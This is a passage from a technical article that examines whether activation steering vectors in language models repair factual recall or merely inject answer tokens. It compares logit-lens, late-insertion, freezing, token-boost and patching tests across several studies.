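In the Llama base model, the best wording reached 88 percent accuracy with the vector applied at layer 4, compared with 5.6 percent for the lens. The vectors also worked on wordings other than the one they came from, with an average accuracy of 63.2 percent. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of the top 50 tokens in a vector's projection matched any correct answer for the task, depending on the model. Even vectors with over 90 percent accuracy for past tenses had seemingly meaningless top tokens, such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation and do not point toward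 answers.

However, steering usually succeeded only where the answer was readable. With a threshold of 10 percent for both measures, steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering alone in ten, and the lens alone in three. Nadaf also says that steering was at least as accurate as the lens for every task on every model, but the detailed results contain exceptions. For example, on English-to-Spanish translation in the Mistral base model, the lens scored 100 percent and steering at most 92.

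### Problems with the comparison

For most tasks, steering counts as successful if the right answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens measure checks only for the answer's first token at the next position. If a model continues with "the city of Canberra", this counts as a steering success, but the lens may not detect the answer. Billa's completion about Big Ben also begins with "the heart of", so a first-token measure would not detect the change to "Paris".

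The study's largest gap between steering and the lens may come from the scoring. On the task of naming a word's first letter, steering reached 96 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama and the lens reached 4.7 percent. According to the paper, an answer counts as correct if the letter occurs anywhere in three generated tokens, so a model that only repeated the word "banana" would pass.

The lens results also come mostly from unsteered prompts, so they show what was readable before the vector had any effect. Nadaf repeated the lens analysis after steering, but for capitals in the Llama base model, the answer was still readable on at most 7.8 percent of prompts at any later layer. This is hard to reconcile with steering accuracy of 66.5 percent, because at the last layer the lens does the same calculation as the model's output step. If the model were about to write "Canberra", the lens would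 have to show it there. Either the capital usually comes after other words, or the analysis checked for the wrong token.

The lens may have searched for the wrong token. In the same Llama model, Billa's lens ranked the right answer first on 68 percent of geography prompts, though these asked for countries, continents and languages. Nadaf also trained a small network to predict capitals from activations and tested it on countries left out of training. Almost every country has its own capital, so the network had no examples of most of the answers it needed. On Gemma it scored zero, as expected. On the Llama base model, the right token was among its top ten guesses 39.6 percent of the time. This could happen if many capitals shared a first token, perhaps because the code split "Lima" and "Lisbon" into pieces that both begin with "L". The lens would then have searched for a piece that the model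 rarely outputs. The paper doesn't list the tokens that were checked, so this is a guess.

The meaningless projections are more convincing than the lens results, but they don't rule out a push toward an answer type. Such a push could add 3 to the score of every capital and 4 to the scores of a few hundred rare word fragments. The fragments would then fill the top of the list, but their scores start too low for them ever to become the answer. The match rate should also be compared with chance. With 90 answers in Mistral's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, random lists would match about 0.3 percent of the time, roughly a tenth of the 3.4 to 3.5 percent that Nadaf found for Mistral. Comparing the average score of all capitals with that of other city names would be a better test than counting matches in the top 50 tokens.

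Nadaf also reports a difference between model families. After steering, the lens found the right answer much more often in the instruction-tuned Mistral, but hardly more often in Llama and Gemma on the tasks where steering had worked without a readable answer. The proposed explanation is that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the residual stream, while in Llama and Gemma they change how later components process it. The evidence is mixed. For the colours of objects, the lens score in Mistral rose from 1.2 to 91.8 percent, but the task has only about eight colours, so a vector that lifted all of them into the top ten would give an almost perfect score whatever object the prompt named. The rise of 100 percentage points for antonyms is harder to explain this way, because that task has many more answers. For capitals, the score in Mistral rose by only 7.8 points, so the pattern doesn't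 hold for every task even within one model.

The basic steering result still holds despite these problems. The same vector raised the share of capitals the Llama base model named correctly from 8 percent to 66.5 percent, so it cannot have been injecting a single capital. But the study doesn't establish that the answers were undetectable before the output, or how much of the gain came from making capitals in general more likely.

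### Why Billa and Nadaf disagree

Billa found that a vector's projection onto its target predicts how well it steers, while Nadaf found that vectors can steer well even when their projections are meaningless. The vectors in the two studies had to produce different effects, which explains most of the disagreement.

Each of Billa's vectors had one fixed target. The geography vector, for example, came from 56 prompts with the answer "Spanish" and had to make that word more likely on 508 prompts with other answers. For some of these, such as "Paris is the capital of", "Spanish" is the wrong type of answer. The most direct way to make "Spanish" more likely is to raise its logit, which is what the projection measures.

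Nadaf's vectors had to produce a different answer for almost every country, so a strong projection onto one capital would have made a vector worse at the task. Nadaf also used a different training contrast, comparing the same queries with and without worked examples, which mostly removes the answer token from the vector. Billa's contrast puts the answer token into the vector because it compares prompts with different answers.

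The difference between fixed and varying targets also helps explain why the vectors worked at different depths. Billa's vectors worked near the end of the model, where activations already resemble the coming output. Nadaf's worked best much earlier, on average at layer 6.5 of 32 for capitals in the Llama base model, which leaves most of the layers to compute the answer. This agrees with Agarwal's finding that relation vectors work in middle layers while answer vectors need late ones.

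A weak projection therefore doesn't mean that a vector will fail at a task with many answers. Both papers are single-author preprints, and the largest model in either has 9 billion parameters. They differ in their prompts, their scoring and how they choose the steering strength, so the explanation still needs a direct test. A researcher could build a fixed-answer vector and a function vector in the same model, add each at every layer, and measure the same first-token logits on the same held-out countries.

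### When the vector does nothing on new prompts

Function vectors don't work equally well in all models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 11 tasks in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also tested task vectors, which replace an activation with one taken from a prompt with worked examples, whereas function vectors are added to the existing activation. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieves when its prompt includes five worked examples.

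| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues scored only the most probable next token, so function vectors can work without the several tokens that Nadaf allowed. But in about a quarter of the combinations, even the best settings recovered less than half of the ordinary accuracy. These figures are probably optimistic, because the table reports the best result from a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads.

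The number of heads used to build the function vector could make a large difference. For capitals in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the model's total by the paper's count, and it kept improving up to 512. The default for models of this size is at most 16. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

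A vector that doesn't produce "Ankara" on the Turkish prompt may therefore be either an injection or a function vector that works poorly in this model or at this layer. The "Canberra" logit helps to distinguish the two. If it rises about as much on the Turkish prompt as on the Australian one, the vector is injecting "Canberra". If neither the "Canberra" logit nor the "Ankara" logit changes, the researcher should try other layers and strengths before drawing a conclusion.

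## Separating the direct effect from later layers' work

Tests on other countries show whether a vector's effect depends on the prompt, but not whether the vector changed the logits directly or through later layers. Three experiments can help answer the second question. Each replaces ordinary steering with a simpler intervention and measures how much of the correction remains.

A convenient measure of the correction is the gain, which is the change in the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer:

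$$G = \Delta_{\text{Canberra}} - \Delta_{\text{Sydney}}$$

The $\Delta$ terms already account for the rescaling of the old logits. In the running example, the gain is 4. Counting corrected answers is less informative, because an intervention that kept only 40 percent of this gain would still put "Canberra" ahead, leaving the count unchanged.

### Adding the vector after the last layer

Late insertion puts the vector where no later layer can process it.

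1. Steer the model in the usual way, and record the gain and the final normalisation scale $\rho$.
2. Run the same prompt without steering to the end of the last layer.
3. Add the same vector at the same strength to the final state at the last position, then normalise and unembed.
4. Divide the new gain by the old one.

If 80 percent or more of the effect survives on most of the prompts that the vector corrects, the direct route is enough to explain the correction. A fixed vector's direct effect barely varies between prompts, so this result indicates an injection, though possibly a broad one that raises every capital's logit. If less than about 20 percent survives, later layers produced most of the effect. These thresholds are only rules of thumb, and both routes matter in the wide range between them. The share can exceed 100 percent if later layers oppose the vector's direct effect.

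Rebuilding the vector at the last layer is a mistake, because a difference of means from last-layer activations contains whatever the model was about to output. The rebuilt vector may inject "Canberra" even if the original middle-layer vector did not. Raising the strength until the answer changes is also a mistake, because any vector that favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" even slightly will eventually change the answer.

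Very high strength distorts the comparison even when both runs use the same value. The logits in both runs approach the same limit as the strength grows (Proposition 4.1), so almost all of the steering effect remains when the vector is inserted late, whatever the vector does at moderate strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" where steering favours the target tokens but the probabilities have not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The weakest strength that reliably corrects the answer is a sensible one to measure at, and repeating the measurement at half that strength is a useful check.

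Normalisation can distort the result at moderate strength too. Suppose late insertion gives a gain of 4 at a final scale of 8. If later layers lengthen the final state in the ordinary run, raising the scale to 10, the vector's direct contribution in that run is only 3.2, so late insertion overstates it by a quarter. Multiplying the late-insertion gain by the ratio of the scales, 8/10, corrects for this.

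### Holding later outputs at their unsteered values

Freezing leaves the vector at its usual layer but keeps it from changing the outputs of chosen components. The researcher first runs the prompt without steering and stores the output of every later attention and MLP block at every position. The researcher then runs the prompt with the vector added and replaces some or all of these blocks' outputs with the stored ones.

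If the researcher freezes everything, the final state is $h + \alpha v$, the same as with late insertion. The two experiments should then give identical logits, which is a good check on the code. The same thresholds also apply. Freezing is more useful when some components are left unfrozen. The table shows invented gains for one vector.

| Later outputs free to change | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
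| Attention only | 1.5 |
| MLPs only | 1.2 |
| Both | 4.0 |

A quarter of this gain is direct. Attention alone adds 0.5 and the MLPs alone add 0.2, but together they add 3.0, so most of the correction needs both. For example, attention heads might retrieve information about Australia that the MLPs then turn into "Canberra". Freezing attention removes 2.8 of the gain and freezing the MLPs removes 2.5. These losses add up to more than the total gain, so they can't be treated as each component's share of it.

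Attention can be divided further into a head's attention weights, which determine which positions it reads, and its values, which determine what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues freeze one or the other by running the model without steering, storing the weights or values, and inserting them into a steered run on the same text. For longer outputs, they repeat both runs for each new token.

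If the vector works by making heads at the last position attend more strongly to "Australia", freezing the attention weights should remove the gain. If the gain survives frozen attention weights but disappears with frozen values, it requires a change in what the heads copy, but not in where they attend. The copied content could be new information about Australia or could come from the vector itself.

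Every attention and MLP block normalises its input, which complicates freezing at high steering strength. If the vector doubles the input's norm, the block receives the prompt's own information at half its usual size. The block may then write less about Australia even if it doesn't respond to the vector's content. Freezing the block restores its unsteered output, so the steered model may do better than it did with nothing frozen. A surviving share well above 100 percent at high strength may therefore indicate damage from steering.

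### Replacing the vector with a token boost

Token-boost controls discard the vector and change the tokens' chances directly. They can take three forms.

**A constant logit shift.** This is the average-shift control from the tests on other countries, now applied to the Australian prompt. Unlike late insertion, it reproduces everything that stays the same across prompts, including constant effects that later layers produce. Comparing the two controls separates cases that either would confuse:

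| How the vector works | Gain surviving late insertion | Gain surviving as a constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Raises "Canberra" directly | About 100% | About 100% |
| Makes later layers raise "Canberra" on every prompt | About 0% | About 100% |
| Makes later layers raise every capital | About 0% | About 100% |
| Makes later layers select the capital of the country in the prompt | About 0% | About 0% |

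Only the last row is compatible with a repair. The average must use prompts with other answers, because averaging over Australian prompts would reproduce the whole gain for any vector. The strength must also stay moderate, as with late insertion.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect constant shifts. It assumes that a model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions, and that the weights that read a concept point along that concept's own direction. If $m$ is the amount of the concept direction $d$ that a researcher adds to an activation $h$, then

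$$\log\frac{p(c \mid h + m d)}{p(c' \mid h + m d)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid h)}{p(c' \mid h)} + a\,m$$

where $c$ is the concept, $c'$ is the alternative, and the slope $a$ doesn't depend on the prompt. This makes a constant shift a reasonable default explanation. But the equation concerns concepts, and a concept need not be a token. If $c$ is "answer with the capital", a constant increase in its odds could still produce "Canberra" for Australia and "Ankara" for Turkey.

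**A scaled unembedding row.** Here the researcher adds the unembedding row for "Canberra" to the final state, scaled so that it raises the "Canberra" logit as much as steering did. If $\Delta$ is that rise, the scale is approximately

$$c = \frac{\rho\,\Delta}{w_{\text{Canberra}} \cdot u_{\text{Canberra}}}$$

Adding the row lengthens the final state and changes $\rho$, so the scale needs adjusting on a few prompts. This control matches the rise in "Canberra" by design, so the control's success on Australian prompts shows little, and other prompts give the more useful comparison. If the row also reproduces the vector's mistakes, such as "Canberra" as the capital of New Zealand, and the vector corrects nothing that the row doesn't, a boost to "Canberra" is enough to explain the vector's effect. If the vector also corrects the answer for Turkey and the row doesn't, the vector does something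 more, though it may only be boosting every capital's token.

One control writes the answer's first token into the prompt instead of steering. This acts like an enormous boost to that token at one position and no boost at any other. When the factual answer is one word, the control supplies the whole answer, so it reproduces the full correction however the vector works. The control is informative when the model writes more text. If the model writes equally accurate sentences about the city after a supplied "Canberra" and under steering, the vector may have contributed only the first word.

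### A maths vector that mainly promotes "To"

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025, revised 2026), Sinii and colleagues used a written token as a control. They trained their steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of computing them as differences of means. They adjusted only the vector, so that the model more often reached the correct final answer to a maths problem. They trained one vector at a time in each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested each one on six maths benchmarks.

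The table gives average scores when the models sample their answers at random from the predicted probabilities.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the penultimate layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, the last-layer vector alone achieves about half the improvement of full fine-tuning. No layers follow it, so it can only affect the output directly. Across 1,000 problems, it raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the first word of the answer.

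Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Qwen's score rose by 10 to 11 points, both with random sampling and when the model always chose the most probable token. They estimated that this was about three quarters of the vector's gain. Their raw scores imply that the vector gained 15.1 points with sampling and 13.9 without it, so the share lies between 66 and 79 percent. "To" may help because it tends to open a worked solution ("To find the area ..."), though the experiment doesn't test this. The rest of the gain could come from other tokens or from later positions, where the vector still acts.

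Llama showed a weaker form of the same effect. The last-layer vector closed only about a fifth of the gap to full fine-tuning. It favoured variants of "final" and "Step", and mainly raised "Step" at the first position. Writing "Step" into the prompt also improved the score. When the model always chose the most probable token, this prompt change scored higher than the vector, which the researchers attribute to the vector disturbing later steps. In that setting the vector barely improved on the unsteered model, scoring 21.6 compared with 21.5. After training on a second set of problems, the last-layer vectors again favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

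The three-quarters share doesn't carry over to factual vectors. "To" is not the answer to any of the problems, and Qwen still had to do the mathematics after writing it. With a one-word fact, the boosted token is the answer, so the model has no later work to do. A closer factual parallel would be a vector that injects an opening phrase such as "The capital city is", after which the model might recall "Canberra" by its usual route.

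The experiment is more relevant as a warning about how researchers describe a vector's purpose. Training rewarded correct answers and didn't specifically reward "To", yet the last-layer vector ended up mostly boosting that one opening word. A factual vector trained only to increase accuracy could also turn out to be a token boost.

### What one remaining layer adds

A vector at the penultimate layer passes through one more attention block and one more MLP, which together improve Qwen's score by 7.5 points over the last-layer vector. To find out how, Sinii and colleagues moved the trained penultimate vector to different points in the last layer. When it bypassed the whole layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only attention, it kept over half of its gain, which they take as a sign that the MLP contributes the most.

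That inference works only if "gain" means the part of the improvement lost by bypassing the layer. The last-layer vector achieves two thirds of the penultimate vector's improvement over the unsteered model (15.1 of 22.6 points). If the penultimate vector keeps a similar share when it bypasses the whole layer, it could keep half after bypassing attention without any contribution from the MLP.

Stronger evidence for the MLP's role comes from another vector, trained between the last attention block and the last MLP. It scored 38.8, compared with 29.4 for the vector added after the MLP. Both vectors bypass attention, so only the MLP can account for this difference of more than 9 points. In Llama, a vector trained at the same point scored 19.9, about the same as the penultimate vector.

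The penultimate vector in Qwen therefore acts both directly and through the MLP. In example outputs, these effects together promote "To" at the start, words about procedure such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that begin new lines or comments in Python code. Much of this still looks like a preference for certain tokens, but the MLP's output also depends on the current context, so it can promote a token only where it fits.

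The researchers also measured how much a vector's effect varies from token to token. For each token in the model's text, they calculated how steering changed the final state, then compared that change with the average. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.92 for the penultimate vector, about 0.7 for several vectors in the middle layers, and 0.41 for the vector at layer 1. At 0.7, the average direction accounts for about half of the squared length of a typical change. A vector added many layers before the end can therefore still have a large constant effect on the final state. A researcher with a factual vector could make the same comparison across countries, then project the average change onto the vocabulary to see whether it favours "Canberra".

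Normalisation can also make a vector appear useless. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen scored only about 21, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. When the researchers moved the training point past the normalisation at the start of layer 25, most of the drop in score disappeared. A weak effect at a single layer is therefore poor evidence that later components do not use a vector, and neighbouring layers are worth testing.

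### Attention heads that write the same thing every time

The gain from a vector can vanish under late insertion even though the vector never affects recall. Attention heads offer one way for this to happen. If the researcher adds $\alpha v$ at every position, a head that reads position $j$ with weight $A_j$ also copies a transformed version of the vector from there. Let $g$ be the gain in that layer's normalisation, $\rho_j$ the scale at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ the matrix that combines the head's value and output steps. The vector's own contribution to the head's output is

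$$\sum_j A_j\,\frac{\alpha\,(g \odot v)\,W_{OV}}{\rho_j} = \alpha\,k\,(g \odot v)\,W_{OV}, \qquad k = \sum_j \frac{A_j}{\rho_j}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The direction is fixed because the prompt affects only $k$, which is a positive number.

If we leave out normalisation, $k$ is always 1, because attention weights sum to 1. The head then adds the same vector on every prompt, whatever its attention pattern. Sinii and colleagues use this simplified version to explain another of their results in Qwen. They recovered the full gain by adding the penultimate vector to the values of only one head in the last layer, together with the usual addition after attention.

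Cheng and colleagues project these fixed outputs onto the vocabulary and find that they can be readable even when the original vector is not. For one vector in Gemma 2 2B, the vector's own top tokens included "disambiguazione" and "Lähteet", which have no obvious connection with its purpose. The outputs of important heads for the same vector included the obviously relevant "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". The paper's main illustration shows selected words from each head's top 20, and the researchers reversed the sign of some outputs before reading them, so the lists look tidier than the raw results. The projection itself involves no such choices, and anyone with the model's weights can calculate it.

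In the Australian example, a vector may have no projection onto "Canberra", but a later head may convert it into a signal that strongly raises that token's logit. This is still an injection, because the head does the same on every prompt. Adding the vector after that head, or freezing the head's values, removes the effect, so either result could be mistaken for evidence that later layers recalled the capital.

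To test whether the heads are injecting the answer, the researcher can calculate each important head's fixed output, multiply it by the measured $k$ and the steering strength, and add up the resulting effects on "Canberra" and "Sydney". If these effects account for at least 80 percent of the downstream gain and are about as large on prompts about other countries, the heads are injecting the answer. Cheng and colleagues also describe a way to remove only the fixed contribution, by subtracting the normalised vector from each head's value input. This is narrower than freezing the values, which also removes anything that earlier heads and MLPs wrote in response to steering.

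Losing the gain after this subtraction doesn't by itself prove an injection. Later layers could use a head's fixed output as an instruction to name the capital, much as function vectors are supposed to work. The projection onto "Canberra" and the results for Turkey together distinguish the two explanations. MLPs need separate tests because they respond nonlinearly and have no such fixed direction.

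### How far logit boosts can go without a vector

Token boosts can be effective enough to serve as a steering method. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, which changes a model's style by adjusting its logits and leaves its activations alone. SWAI first uses labelled texts to score how strongly each token is associated with a style, such as simple or advanced English. At each generation step, it takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest style scores. This multiplies the odds of each boosted token relative to an unboosted one by about 4.5.

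The researchers tested reading level and politeness. For reading level, they asked two Llama models to rewrite news articles at one of three levels, and GPT-4o judged the level of each result.

| Model | Task | Prompting alone | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading level | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Reading level | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Politeness | 49.5% | 79.2% |

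These improvements are large, but prompting was a weak baseline. The models had no instruction tuning, and their prompted scores for reading level were close to the one third expected from guessing. Three human readers also recognised the intended level in 63 to 78 percent of texts, depending on the level, so the evidence doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgement.

An and colleagues argue that activation steering can damage a model's fluency or reasoning, but they don't compare SWAI with it. Their baselines include GeDi and DExperts, older methods that adjust token probabilities using additional language models. The results therefore don't show whether logit boosts match activation steering. They do show that boosting suitable tokens can change style substantially, so a similar change under activation steering is weak evidence that the vector did more than boost such tokens.

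The paper includes a control that would also suit factual vectors. The researchers kept the same style scores but assigned them to tokens at random. Accuracy on reading levels fell by 28 to 46 percentage points, which shows that the improvement depended on boosting the right tokens. Using the scores for advanced English when the target was elementary English reduced accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. To test factual vectors, researchers could shuffle the average logit shift among tokens in the same way. If the shuffled shift corrected as many answers as the original, the corrections would not depend on which tokens the shift favoured.

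Accuracy also depends on the size of the boost. For reading levels in the larger model, it was 64.7 percent with a boost of 1.0, peaked at 84.5 percent with 1.5, and declined at 2.0 and 2.5. A comparison with activation steering would therefore require tuning the strength of each method separately, on prompts outside the test set, because a poorly chosen strength could make either one look worse than it is.

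SWAI also differs from a constant logit shift because it adds its fixed boost of 1.5 only to favoured tokens in the model's current top 100. This filter could hide an injection in a factual test. If SWAI favoured "Canberra", it would boost that token on the Australian prompt, where it is already a strong candidate, but probably not on a prompt about water. This would look as if the model recognised when "Canberra" was relevant, although the filter had only excluded an improbable token. A token-boost control for a steering vector should therefore apply to the whole vocabulary, as the vector's direct effect does.

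## Checking whether factual recall was repaired

Passing the earlier tests shows that a vector's effect depends on the prompt, but not that the model's own retrieval has recovered. To show a repair, a researcher also needs evidence that the failed step now works and that the model can answer questions that depend on the fact.

### What should change inside the model

Each step in the three-step account of recall can fail in its own way, so a repair should look different in each case.

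| Step that failed | What steering should change | What should remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | The activation at "Australia" now contains "Canberra" | Restoring the unsteered activation at "Australia" |
| Relation reaching the last position | The last position now reflects "the capital of" | Blocking its attention to those words |
| Attribute extraction | Heads at the last position now draw "Canberra" from "Australia" | Blocking their attention to "Australia" |

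The logit lens is a poor way to check the first row, because even in successful recall the answer ranked only about 1,000th at the subject's position. Patching works better: copy the activation at "Australia" from the steered run into an unsteered run and measure how much of the gain returns. If steering repaired enrichment, most of the gain should return. A vector added only at the last position can't produce this result. Attention doesn't carry information back to earlier positions, so the activation at "Australia" is the same in both runs.

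Such a vector could still repair extraction, but only if "Canberra" was already available to extract. To test this, the researcher can copy the activation at "Australia" from the failing prompt into a reworded prompt that the model completes correctly. If the model still answers "Canberra", the copied activation probably contained enough information for extraction.

To test extraction itself, the researcher blocks attention from the last position to "Australia" and measures steering's gain again. The block lowers the "Canberra" logit even without a vector, so both the steered and the unsteered run need it. The share of the gain that depends on the subject is then

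$$S = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{blocked}}}{G}$$

If $S$ is near zero, the vector supplied "Canberra" without using the subject. A value near one suggests that the model retrieved the answer from "Australia", unless the researcher also added the vector there, in which case the heads may have copied it.

A repair can also give a fairly low $S$, because information can reach the last position by several routes. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) found this with facts stated in the prompt, such as "My dog's name is Pepper". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, copying the activation at "Pepper" into a prompt that named the dog Rocky switched the model's preference completely. But blocking the answer position's attention to "Pepper" removed at most 59 percent of the gain, apparently because information about the name had already spread to other tokens. The experiment used only seven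 facts. For facts stored in the weights, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also describes several mechanisms whose effects add up.

The researcher should therefore apply the same block to facts the model recalls without steering. If the block removes half of the lead that "Paris" has on the prompt about France, and steering did repair recall of the Australian fact, the block should also remove about half of the Australian answer's gain.

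### Why a successful edit does not locate the fault

If adding a vector where the fault seems to be fixes the output, that does not prove the fault was there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They repeated the method of *Inference-Time Intervention* in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on each attention head. It then steers the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones.

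With difference-of-means vectors, steering these 16 heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones. Wang and Veitch then optimised the edits directly to favour truthful answers. At the chosen heads, the optimised edits were about as effective as fine-tuning the output weights of every attention layer, but at random heads they were often just as effective. When 24 random heads were edited one at a time, five matched the fine-tuning, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The difference-of-means result is therefore not enough to show that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

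The random heads could influence the answer, but had looked useless because the original vectors were poor. The optimised edits could vary in strength with the input, so they were more flexible than a fixed steering vector. The researchers also scored truthfulness by multiplying the true rate by the informative rate, and this product can rise even if the model gets no more facts right. That weakness makes it harder to judge how much the edits achieved, but it doesn't explain why random heads did as well as the chosen ones.

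Work on editing model weights supports the same conclusion. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject with noise and then restores activations at selected places to see which ones recover the answer. They also tried to overwrite each fact with a false answer by editing the MLP weights at different layers. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. Layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

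These edits replaced correct answers, so there was no fault to find. Even when a vector corrects a wrong answer, its success doesn't show which step had failed. For example, if a vector at the extraction heads produces "Canberra", extraction may already have been working, but on a subject representation that lacked the capital. Identifying the failed step requires separate evidence, such as the patching and blocking tests.

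Comparing the suspected head or layer with random ones is also useful, provided the researcher builds and tunes a vector at each with equal care. According to Wang and Veitch, a behaviour is not localised in any useful sense at a site that does no better than a random one. If the suspected site does better, that is still only weak evidence of a fault there, since some sites are easier to steer from.

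### What should change in the answers

A repaired fact should survive rewording, so "Australia's seat of government is" should also lead to "Canberra". Hase and colleagues measure this with a paraphrase score, the share of the possible improvement in the target's probability that an edit achieves on reworded prompts:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. A vector that injects "Canberra" can score just as well, so a high score is necessary for a repair but doesn't prove that one occurred.

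Their neighbourhood score measures whether the target's probability changes for similar subjects, and a score of 1 means no change. Like KL divergence, it can miss an injection on prompts where "Canberra" is very improbable, so the change in the "Canberra" logit is again the better measure.

Questions that depend on the fact are a stricter test of recall. To complete "The river that flows through the capital of Australia is the" with "Molonglo", the model has to use the fact that Canberra is the capital without naming it. The researcher first needs to check that the unsteered model can complete "The river that flows through Canberra is the", because otherwise a failure on the longer question could come from not knowing the river. A vector that only raises the "Canberra" logit may make the model answer "Canberra" instead of a river, or may not change the answer.

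A failure isn't conclusive if the vector was added only at the last position. The model may have to identify the capital earlier in the sentence, so the researcher should also try other positions.

Jumle's main experiment included questions of this kind. It used 12 facts about a user, such as the names of their dog and sister, each stored as the average change it caused in late-layer activations. In later conversations, Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters received this vector instead of a restatement of the fact. Some prompts needed the fact without asking for it, such as a request for a birthday message to the sister.

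The models used the fact correctly in at most 15 percent of their replies to such prompts, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the conversation. At twice the strength that worked best, most replies contained the stored word but misused it, usually by repeating it. For example, one reply to a question about the dog's name began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

Yes/no questions gave an even clearer result. Without the vector, both models answered "No" to everything, which was right half the time. The vector never improved accuracy, whereas having the fact in the conversation raised it to 94 percent. On the larger model, the vector raised the right answer's margin by 0.78 when "Yes" was right and lowered it by 0.73 when "No" was right, which is close to a constant shift toward "Yes". A test on Australia should likewise pair "Is Australia's capital on the coast?" with questions whose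 right answer is "Yes".

Jumle's vectors stored new facts and acted only in late layers, where answer tokens are easiest to inject. Their failures therefore don't show that a vector built to correct knowledge the model already has would also fail. But the 9-billion-parameter model could use the same facts almost perfectly when they were in the conversation, so the failures came from how the vectors stored the facts.

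Finally, a repair shouldn't break answers that were already right. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered models with vectors for correct reasoning and tested each setting on 512 problems. Some answers improved and others got worse, with no consistent overall gain. Steering at more points changed more answers, but mainly increased the number that got worse. Researchers should therefore report corrected and broken answers separately, and compare both with those from a random vector of the same length.

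### Injecting an intermediate step

Questions that depend on a fact can also give a false positive. A vector can inject "Canberra" in a middle layer, and later layers may then work out "Molonglo" from it. The model would answer the question about the river correctly although it still couldn't retrieve the capital.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, built a method on this possibility. They studied multi-hop prompts, which describe their subject without naming it, such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". GPT-2 completes such prompts less well than ones that name the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers suspected that the model fails to recall the missing name, so they supplied it. If $m$ is the set of tokens in the name and $u_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$, the vector is

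$$v = \sum_{t \in m} u_t$$

They multiplied this vector by a strength and added it to the output of one attention layer. This method literally injects tokens, but the injected tokens are "The Great Barrier Reef" rather than the answer, "Australia". In GPT-2 Small, the injection raised the probability of "Australia" by 189 percent.

The experiments used 106 handwritten prompts and 1,000 generated ones in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large. The table gives the average change in the probability of the right answer at the best layer and strength. The last column covers random common words from several parts of speech.

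| Model | Prompts | Missing name | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Handwritten | +45% | −8% to −6% |
| GPT-2 Small | Generated | +424% | −17% to +2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Handwritten | +68% | −10% to −4% |
| GPT-2 Large | Generated | +204% | +4% to +18% |

The percentages are relative, so they can make small changes look large. On the generated prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of less than 0.1 percent, and a 424 percent increase still leaves it below half a percent. The handwritten examples are more impressive. When the researchers injected "Mount Everest" into a prompt about the location of the world's highest peak, the probability of "Himalayan" rose from 3.4 to 22.6 percent.

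The experiment doesn't show whether later layers computed the answer. They could have, because the best injection layers were in the first half of GPT-2 Large and around the middle of GPT-2 Small. But related words often have similar unembedding rows, so a vector made from "Great Barrier Reef" could raise "Australia" directly. Random nouns don't control for this, because few of them are related to Australia. Adding the same vector after the last layer would measure the direct effect. Another control would keep the injection but change the question to what lives on the reef. If "Australia" rises just as much, later layers aren't using the question.

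Even if later layers do compute the answer, the method repairs only the steps after the missing one, and someone still has to supply "The Great Barrier Reef". For a vector that corrects capitals, the river question therefore has to be asked about countries outside the training pairs, because the vector could not have supplied their capitals.

### A vector for missed medical hazards

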